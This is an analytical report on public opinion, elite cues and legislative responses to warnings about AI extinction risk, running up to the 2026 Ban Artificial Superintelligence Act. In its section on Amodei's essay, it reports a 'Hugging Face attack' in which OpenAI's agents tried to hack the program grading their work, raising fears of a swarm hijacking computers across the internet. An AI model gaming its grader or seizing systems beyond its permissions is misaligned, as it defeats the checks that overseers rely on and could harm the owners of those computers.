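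Reviewers were sharply divided over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. Tom Whipple of the Times of London called it compelling and hoped it was wrong. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that the authors were sincere but "just wrong" and had made no scientific case. One of the more damaging reviews, by Clara Collier, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which fear of AI is common. Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work.

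*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is the most detailed attack on both works together. El Louadi argues that by November 2025 nobody had observed any step in the sequence Good and Bostrom described, from self-improvement to disaster. He writes that human researchers had devised every major advance in model design, and that progress had been smooth, with no sudden take-off. He adds that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

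The exam is poor evidence because the best models were already close to full marks and had little room to improve. The rest of the argument is stronger against *AI 2027* than against the book, because *AI 2027* makes dated predictions that readers can check. Yudkowsky and Soares argue about what would happen once someone built a superintelligence, so the fact that nobody had built one doesn't count against them. El Louadi also describes both works as asserting near-certain doom within a decade, which overlooks the second ending of *AI 2027*.

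The hostile reviews illustrate agenda-setting without persuasion. Editors who might never have commissioned an article on superintelligence published reviews by critics who thought the idea absurd, and readers learned from them that people were arguing about it. The effect on general opinion looks small, since fear for humanity's future barely changed between the Reuters/Ipsos polls taken before and after the book appeared.

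### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of audience members' views before and after they heard the book's argument in person at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

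About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both questionnaires. On each, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but this overstates the change because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

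| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most and became more confident in them. Only two experts changed their answers, and both moved in the opposite direction. The argument may be persuasive when people first hear it and less so once they know the replies. Equally, people who have already thought about a question may have less reason to change their answer after an hour.

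The audience was very unlike the public, since people who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly interested in the subject already. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of undergraduates surveyed at the same university in 2024 and 70% of respondents to a national poll in 2023. AI researchers who answered a very similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's figure before the talk.

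There are other reasons for caution, several of which Kestin and Soares list. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even anonymously. Forty people filled in the first form but not the second, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The second questionnaire came straight after the event, so the survey can't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey is decent evidence that a good talk can change the opinions of some interested newcomers in the short term.

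### The distraction argument

Many critics think that convincing people of the extinction risk from AI does harm, because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing. This complaint predates ChatGPT. In a 2022 paper, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, several of the specialists interviewed said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One said that Bostrom and Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject very easy to talk about but doesn't show that the greatest risk lies there. *Nature* published the best-known version of the complaint in a 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial and disagrees with it.

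Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The public, journalists and officials can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harms, such as biased decisions, false information and lost privacy.
3. Problems that get less attention get less policy.
4. Therefore talk of extinction leaves present harms with less policy.

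The argument is about whether the warnings have a downside. Someone could accept it and still think the warnings worthwhile if the danger of extinction were large enough to outweigh the downside.

One topic displaces another on a front page or at a two-day summit. This is less clearly true over several years, because attention to AI as a whole can grow. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. For example, a person who reads that nobody fully understands how these systems work may become more worried about both extinction and the use of AI in mortgage decisions.

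Most of the dispute is about the second step, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be equally lively for each topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

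People who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms (by 0.18 points). In the third and largest experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

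One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been due to chance. The distraction effect may therefore exist for some questions, but a large effect should have shown up in the third experiment.

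In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The study's design supports little more than that. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower. A test closer to agenda-setting would make them choose between dangers. The researchers collected some rankings in the earlier experiments but based their main test on the ratings.

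The content studies measured how much space extinction took up in the news, which the experiments could not do. It accounted for about 7% of the articles that reported any harm, so it can't have displaced very much. A related complaint, made in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, is that rich countries dwell on hypothetical suffering and overlook real suffering in poorer ones, including the harm that misinformation had already done in Kenya. African outlets gave existential risk less space than those of any other region and gave societal harms the most, at 55.6%, so their journalists do not seem to have taken their priorities from Silicon Valley.

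The critics' main reply remains unanswered. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but point out that they leave open what happens to research funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. A minister with one AI bill to write this year, or a grant committee with a fixed budget, faces a trade-off that a survey respondent does not.

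Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, come closest to testing the argument at that level. They are mostly philosophers, although Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. They collected versions of the argument from the press and found four effects that critics blame on talk of extinction: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and legislators doing the same. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

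ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear of AI and the investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Whether warnings about AI serve the people who make them is a separate question. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also cite earlier research that found public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown.

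Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which seems right, but critics who have not made their case could still be correct. Funding for AI ethics held steady during an enormous boom in AI, and it might have grown much faster without the attention to extinction, as critics fear. The Californian example is also out of date, since Newsom signed a law on frontier models the following year, though a governor can sign laws on both present harms and frontier models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose between the two.

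El Louadi claims the damage is already visible in misdirected funding, rules that favour the dominant companies and a public that accepts present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. His example of misdirected resources is the rising cost of AI research, but companies spent that money on building models, so it does not show where regulators put their effort. A better test would compare how many staff, hearings and grants governments devoted to each kind of harm before and after 2023. In Britain, where the government had put extinction at the centre of an international summit, a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The warning shows that some legislators thought the risk of distraction was real and were still paying attention to present harms.

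Some campaigners now think that warning about extinction is a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They work for advocacy organisations and tested the messages as campaigners would, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it, but it agrees with the Zurich ratings. If it holds, it would also give people who fear extinction a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

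## Statements by company heads, scientists and political leaders

Few voters can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape its makers' control, so many base their opinions on elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or parties. Americans have received conflicting cues about superintelligence from Nobel laureates, chief executives, a pope and a president.

### When leaders agree and when they divide

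John Zaller, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of elite cues in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A summary by the Social Science Research Council lists its four premises. People differ greatly in how much political news they take in. They are critical of a message only to the extent that they know about politics. They rarely hold fixed views on specific issues, so they form an opinion when asked. To form it, they rely mostly on whichever ideas are uppermost in their minds.

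*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 2012) opens with President Nixon's 1971 television announcement of wage and price controls, made as inflation approached 7%. The controls were a major departure from his own policy, but commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised them. Attentive citizens of both parties tend to follow their leaders when those leaders agree like this. If leaders divide by party, attentive citizens adopt their own side's view and reject the other, so public opinion divides too.

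A made-up example shows why attention matters. Suppose 80% of attentive voters and 20% of inattentive voters hear an argument, and three in four of those who hear it accept it unless they recognise it as the other party's. If both parties' leaders make the argument, it convinces 60% of attentive voters (0.8 × 0.75) and 15% of inattentive ones. If only Democratic leaders make it, attentive Republicans recognise the source. Suppose one in ten of those who hear it still accept it, so it convinces 8% of attentive Republicans. Inattentive Republicans don't notice whose argument it is, so it still convinces 15% of them. The gap between the parties is then 52 points among attentive voters and zero among inattentive ones.

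AI fit neither pattern in 2026 because leaders within each party disagreed about it. Attentive Republicans heard President Trump dismiss the danger and his former strategist Steve Bannon insist on it. Attentive Democrats could follow Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, or Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. If Zaller is right, these voters should pick up arguments for both sides from people they trust. Their answers to pollsters should depend heavily on which argument the question brings to mind, and the gap between the parties should be small. If leaders later divide along party lines, the gap should grow and be widest among people who follow politics closely.

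Opinion on the risk of extinction may have begun to divide by party. In the polls, Republicans seem to have grown less worried between 2023 and October 2026, while Democrats seem to have grown more worried. A pollster could compare attentive and inattentive Republicans to check whether Trump, who ridiculed the warnings in September 2026, caused the change.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller wrote that he still thought his model sound, but conceded that his earlier book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Opposition to data centres looks like an example. Trump denounced it in September 2026, and seven weeks later voters sided with the opponents in nearly every local ballot on the subject.

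### Scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He told the New York Times that he wanted to be free to talk about AI's dangers and that part of him regretted his life's work. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

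Hinton explained the change in an interview with MIT Technology Review. Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that the machines might have a better way of learning. Identical copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost instantly, while people teach one another slowly. These are reasons to expect machines to become more capable than people, but they don't show that the machines would be hostile or hard to control.

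Yoshua Bengio had assumed that human-level AI was decades or even a century away. After ChatGPT's release, he came to think it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. He wrote in 2023 that researchers, including himself, had found it hard to accept that their work might be harmful. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own.

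The warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were strong cues for the public because both men were arguing against their own past work, which they clearly understood. But scientists disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thought the fear of extinction was badly mistaken, so citizens who relied on experts had to choose which ones to trust.

### Company heads between warning and promise

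In January 2023 Sam Altman said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" and bring enormous prosperity. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, said that the take-off had started and felt less strange than one might expect.

Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He never withdrew the warning, but he later built one of the world's largest data centres for his own company, xAI.

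In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". His 2025 letter on personal superintelligence mostly promised benefits and only briefly mentioned new safety concerns.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic tended to discuss AI's benefits and its dangers separately. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. In 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the dangers that described humanity as entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

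Two pressures plausibly explain why statements about AI had generally shifted towards its promise by 2025. Companies were raising huge sums for data centres, and investors respond better to talk of prosperity than to talk of extinction. Companies were also dealing with a president who called AI "pure genius" in July 2025, according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*.

### The call for a slower pace, September 2026

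In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and said that AI companies were putting competition before safety. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to control them. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of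 billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps, and training would continue during all of them. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

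Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 there were dangers to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause would be for, but a weaker one to the signatories of the 2023 letter who wanted regulators and auditors in place before dangerous models arrived, since that work did not require having such models to examine.

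Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He added on Sunday that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body (Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*).

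Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is a much smaller concession than it sounds, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and withholding a product would not have prevented it.

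Politicians were less receptive. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Vice-President JD Vance was milder, saying that Americans should not fear AI and that the administration wanted to regulate it "smartly" (Black Enterprise, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'*, 2026). China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

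The company heads risked little by agreeing. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and the joint limits Amodei wanted required government help, which the president had just refused. Until that changed, a rival could endorse the plan while doing little more than giving some evaluators access.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

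### A security chief and a pope

Some prominent people who spoke about AI had no product to promote. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in his annual speech in October 2025 that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and was broadly optimistic about technology, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. He discussed the risk alongside his usual subjects, terrorists and hostile states, and so treated it as an ordinary matter of security planning.

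Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. He gave AI as a reason for the choice, saying it posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He spoke about how people live and work and did not mention extinction, so his statement encouraged people to take AI seriously but concerned superintelligence only indirectly. It may still matter politically, because American Catholics vote for both parties.

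### The argument that the warnings are self-serving

When a chief executive says that his own product might end civilisation, people may suspect him of advertising it. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the fullest case for this suspicion in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan argues that warnings turn the people who build AI into "humanity's reluctant guardians". If the technology could save or destroy everyone, somebody responsible must control it, and the companies present themselves as the obvious candidates for a role that requires vast investment, light regulation and concentrated power.

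The second part of O'Sullivan's argument is that executives talk as though AGI is inevitable, which changes the question from whether to build it to who should build it first. Each company can then justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival, or to China. Since the mid-20th century, forecasters have put human-level AI about two decades away, or less. He thinks this moving date suits the industry because it is close enough to justify investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability.

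O'Sullivan also argues that OpenAI put profit ahead of its mission as soon as the two conflicted, and cites the events of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them all jobs, and Altman returned, while the board members who had tried to restrain him resigned.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors, and that people who warn of extinction reinforce that pitch by making flawed systems look all-powerful. In the institute's view, the warnings also strengthen the case for a race with China, since nobody wants a rival to have so powerful a weapon. The institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This is some evidence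 that companies oversold those methods, but the respondents may have expected other methods to produce AGI.

Other critics say that the companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Bannon told NPR he fears that regulation could give the largest laboratories a competitive "moat" (*Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which was ahead in the market and preparing to sell shares to the public.

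Karpf is most persuasive on the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic would work beside people earning several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's backers paid the evaluators as well as the staff, the two groups would have the same interests. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. His broader claim, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, is less fair. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed making them a legal requirement, though that would not by itself settle who chooses and pays them.

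### Replies

Many people who warn about superintelligence, including Hinton, Bengio and the head of MI5, don't sell AI models, so its reputation doesn't bring them sales. Stuart Russell, who has spent his career at a university, told AP that building superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Academics can gain fame and research grants by alarming the public, but they could probably earn far more by joining a company.

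Some gave up a financial stake in AI. Hinton left a well-paid job, and Coxon left one of the most successful companies in the industry. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they want regulation in order to keep out competitors. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to developers of very expensive models, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders has complained about AI executives funding campaigns against candidates who want serious safeguards. Some companies may, as a critic could argue, want only the rules they write themselves, but the theory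 can't be disproved if supporting a rule and opposing it both count as proof of self-interest.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the company heads to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic", since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But this liability is a poor reason to ignore them. Companies face it only if their products can do serious harm, and an executive who publicly describes the danger makes it easier for a victim to show that he knew about it.

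These replies are about motive, so they leave most of AI Now's complaint unanswered. A retired scientist with pure motives can still help a company attract investors by describing its technology as powerful enough to end the world.

### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. If a company would warn the public 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, its warning should not change anyone's mind. Suppose an independent scientist would warn 60% of the time if the danger was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The scientist's warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who began with a 10% estimate, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise it to 6 to 9, or 40%. Warnings from ten scientists who persuaded one another should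 count for much less than warnings from ten who reached the same view separately.

The available private documents mostly suggest that executives who warned the public about extinction were sincere rather than strategic. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that somebody other than Google should do it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company. But Altman was seeking support from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so the email is weaker evidence than a private diary would be. It also contains the reasoning that O'Sullivan objects to, which Altman could have sincerely believed even though it was very convenient for him.

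Costly actions are better evidence of concern about safety than statements. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so the delay may have cost OpenAI very little. It also notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, which complicates Musk's endorsement of Amodei's call.

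Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic is hard to judge because Amodei thinks a safety-minded company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, so he can defend almost any commercial success as good for safety. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

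A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity by accepting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, or by giving outsiders an irrevocable power to stop its work. Amodei's opposition to broad pre-emption, in which federal rules override state laws, counts slightly in his favour, because one national standard would be simpler for Anthropic to follow. Bringing in an outside evaluator is much weaker evidence if the company can dismiss them.

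However, neither the speakers' sincerity nor their commercial motives determine whether the warnings are true.

### The coalition of left and right

Three days after Amodei's essay, Sanders and Bannon spoke from the same stage in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Other participants included trade union leaders, clergy, child-safety campaigners and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

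Sanders and Bannon come from opposite ends of American politics, whereas cross-party agreements in Washington usually come from moderates. Each was also at odds with people on his own side. Sanders said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and Bannon was defying a president he had helped elect. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes a conflict among Trump's supporters between secular libertarians who love technology and religious conservatives who distrust it.

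Sanders and Bannon agree most about who should not be in charge. Sanders attacks AI billionaires, and Bannon says Americans will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Bannon told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that the issue is ultimately who controls the country. He also gives it a religious meaning, saying "we are summoning the demon". Musk used almost the same words in 2014, though he presumably meant them less literally.

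They want quite different things done about it:

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI** | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Regulate and slow down, without a halt |
| **Who should act** | Congress | The president first, then Congress |
| **China** | A treaty to pause advanced AI on both sides | No chips or technology, and no Chinese nationals at American AI companies |

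Bannon would rather rely on the president than on Congress because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", as quoted in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). This is a fair point about Congress, but his plan depends on a president who had said the day before that a smart president was the only guardrail necessary. Cutting China off would also hurt American laboratories. NPR cites a study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions years later.

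Some on the left reject the alliance altogether. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacks Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with what it calls the fascist right, including an organiser of the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. These critics think the harm of making Bannon respectable outweighs whatever he adds to the campaign.

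On Zaller's account, Bannon gives conservative voters a cue that Sanders could not. As long as a prominent supporter of Trump's movement is demanding limits on AI, a conservative voter can agree without feeling like a Democrat. That might help a bill on safety testing or company liability pass Congress, but it does not settle what to do about China. Amodei wants both export controls and talks with Beijing, so a compromise is conceivable, although Bannon would have to accept negotiating with a government he wants to cut off completely.

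## How legislators took up the subject

Sanders wants Congress to act first and Bannon wants the president to, but a lasting limit on superintelligence would probably need a law either way. Legislators usually take up a new subject in steps: a member mentions it in a speech, a committee calls witnesses, a chamber debates it, a member introduces a bill, a committee votes on the bill, and both chambers pass it.

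Introducing a bill is much easier than getting a committee to vote on it. A bill needs little more than one willing member, and members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 in each two-year term, of which a few hundred become law. A committee vote needs the consent of whoever controls the timetable, who is the committee's chair in Congress and usually the government in Britain. Proposals to ban superintelligence had been introduced as bills in both countries by the end of 2026, but had apparently got no further.

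| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | By 2023 | By 2023 |
| Hearing | Senate, from May 2023; House, June 2025 | Joint committee, December 2025 |
| Debate | No dedicated debate known | Commons and Lords, December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Bill to ban it | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Committee vote on a ban | None known | None known |
| Law banning it | No | No |

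### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman testified in May 2023 at the first of six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held over two years. He said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

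Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages by theme. She found three ideas that company witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead so that AI reflects American values.

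The belief that nobody can stop AI matters most for a ban. Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away", but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Senators also tended to drop witnesses' caveats about AI's benefits. Altman told them that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

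Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen, but her list has 21 names. By her labels, eight worked only in the industry, three combined it with academic or ethics research, and two had left it. The industry's share is therefore between eight and thirteen of 21, depending on whether the last two groups are counted. The thirteen include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and former OpenAI employee William Saunders, who are all known for warning about AI. Most of the others were professors or spoke for news organisations, since one hearing was about journalism.

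The study also can't show that senators got their ideas from companies. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, and both were probably repeating a common phrase. Her claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider slowing the technology is also too strong, because an agency that grants licences can refuse them.

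### A hearing about China, June 2025

Two years later, House members were using the word "superintelligence" themselves, though in a hearing about how to beat China. Three witnesses testified on 25 June: Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

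Beall argued that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win by controlling chip exports and getting AI to soldiers faster. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. For this second race, he wanted a classified programme to test models for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

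In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a country that built superintelligence could bring about an "existential crisis". In his spoken remarks, he left out the first phrase and referred only to "a crisis".

The distinction gives a politician who is tough on China a way to support talks about superintelligence. Its weakness is that the same companies, chips and models are involved in both races. Beall wanted to win the commercial race partly through "deregulation and acceleration", which would presumably also bring superintelligence closer.

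Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that AI, whether American or Chinese, should not be released "until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He called this common sense, but researchers have no reliable way to check a system's values. A rule about release would also apply too late to prevent dangers that arise in testing, such as the Hugging Face attack a year later.

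Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether such a failure in any country, including America, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her question did not fit the idea of a race between countries. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked for the answers in writing.

Most of the other legislators who were alarmed wanted the United States to move faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Representative Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had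 helped to sell cars, while Mahnken said that too much attention to safety absolutely could slow the country down.

### The American bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar rejected the idea that nobody could stop the technology. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

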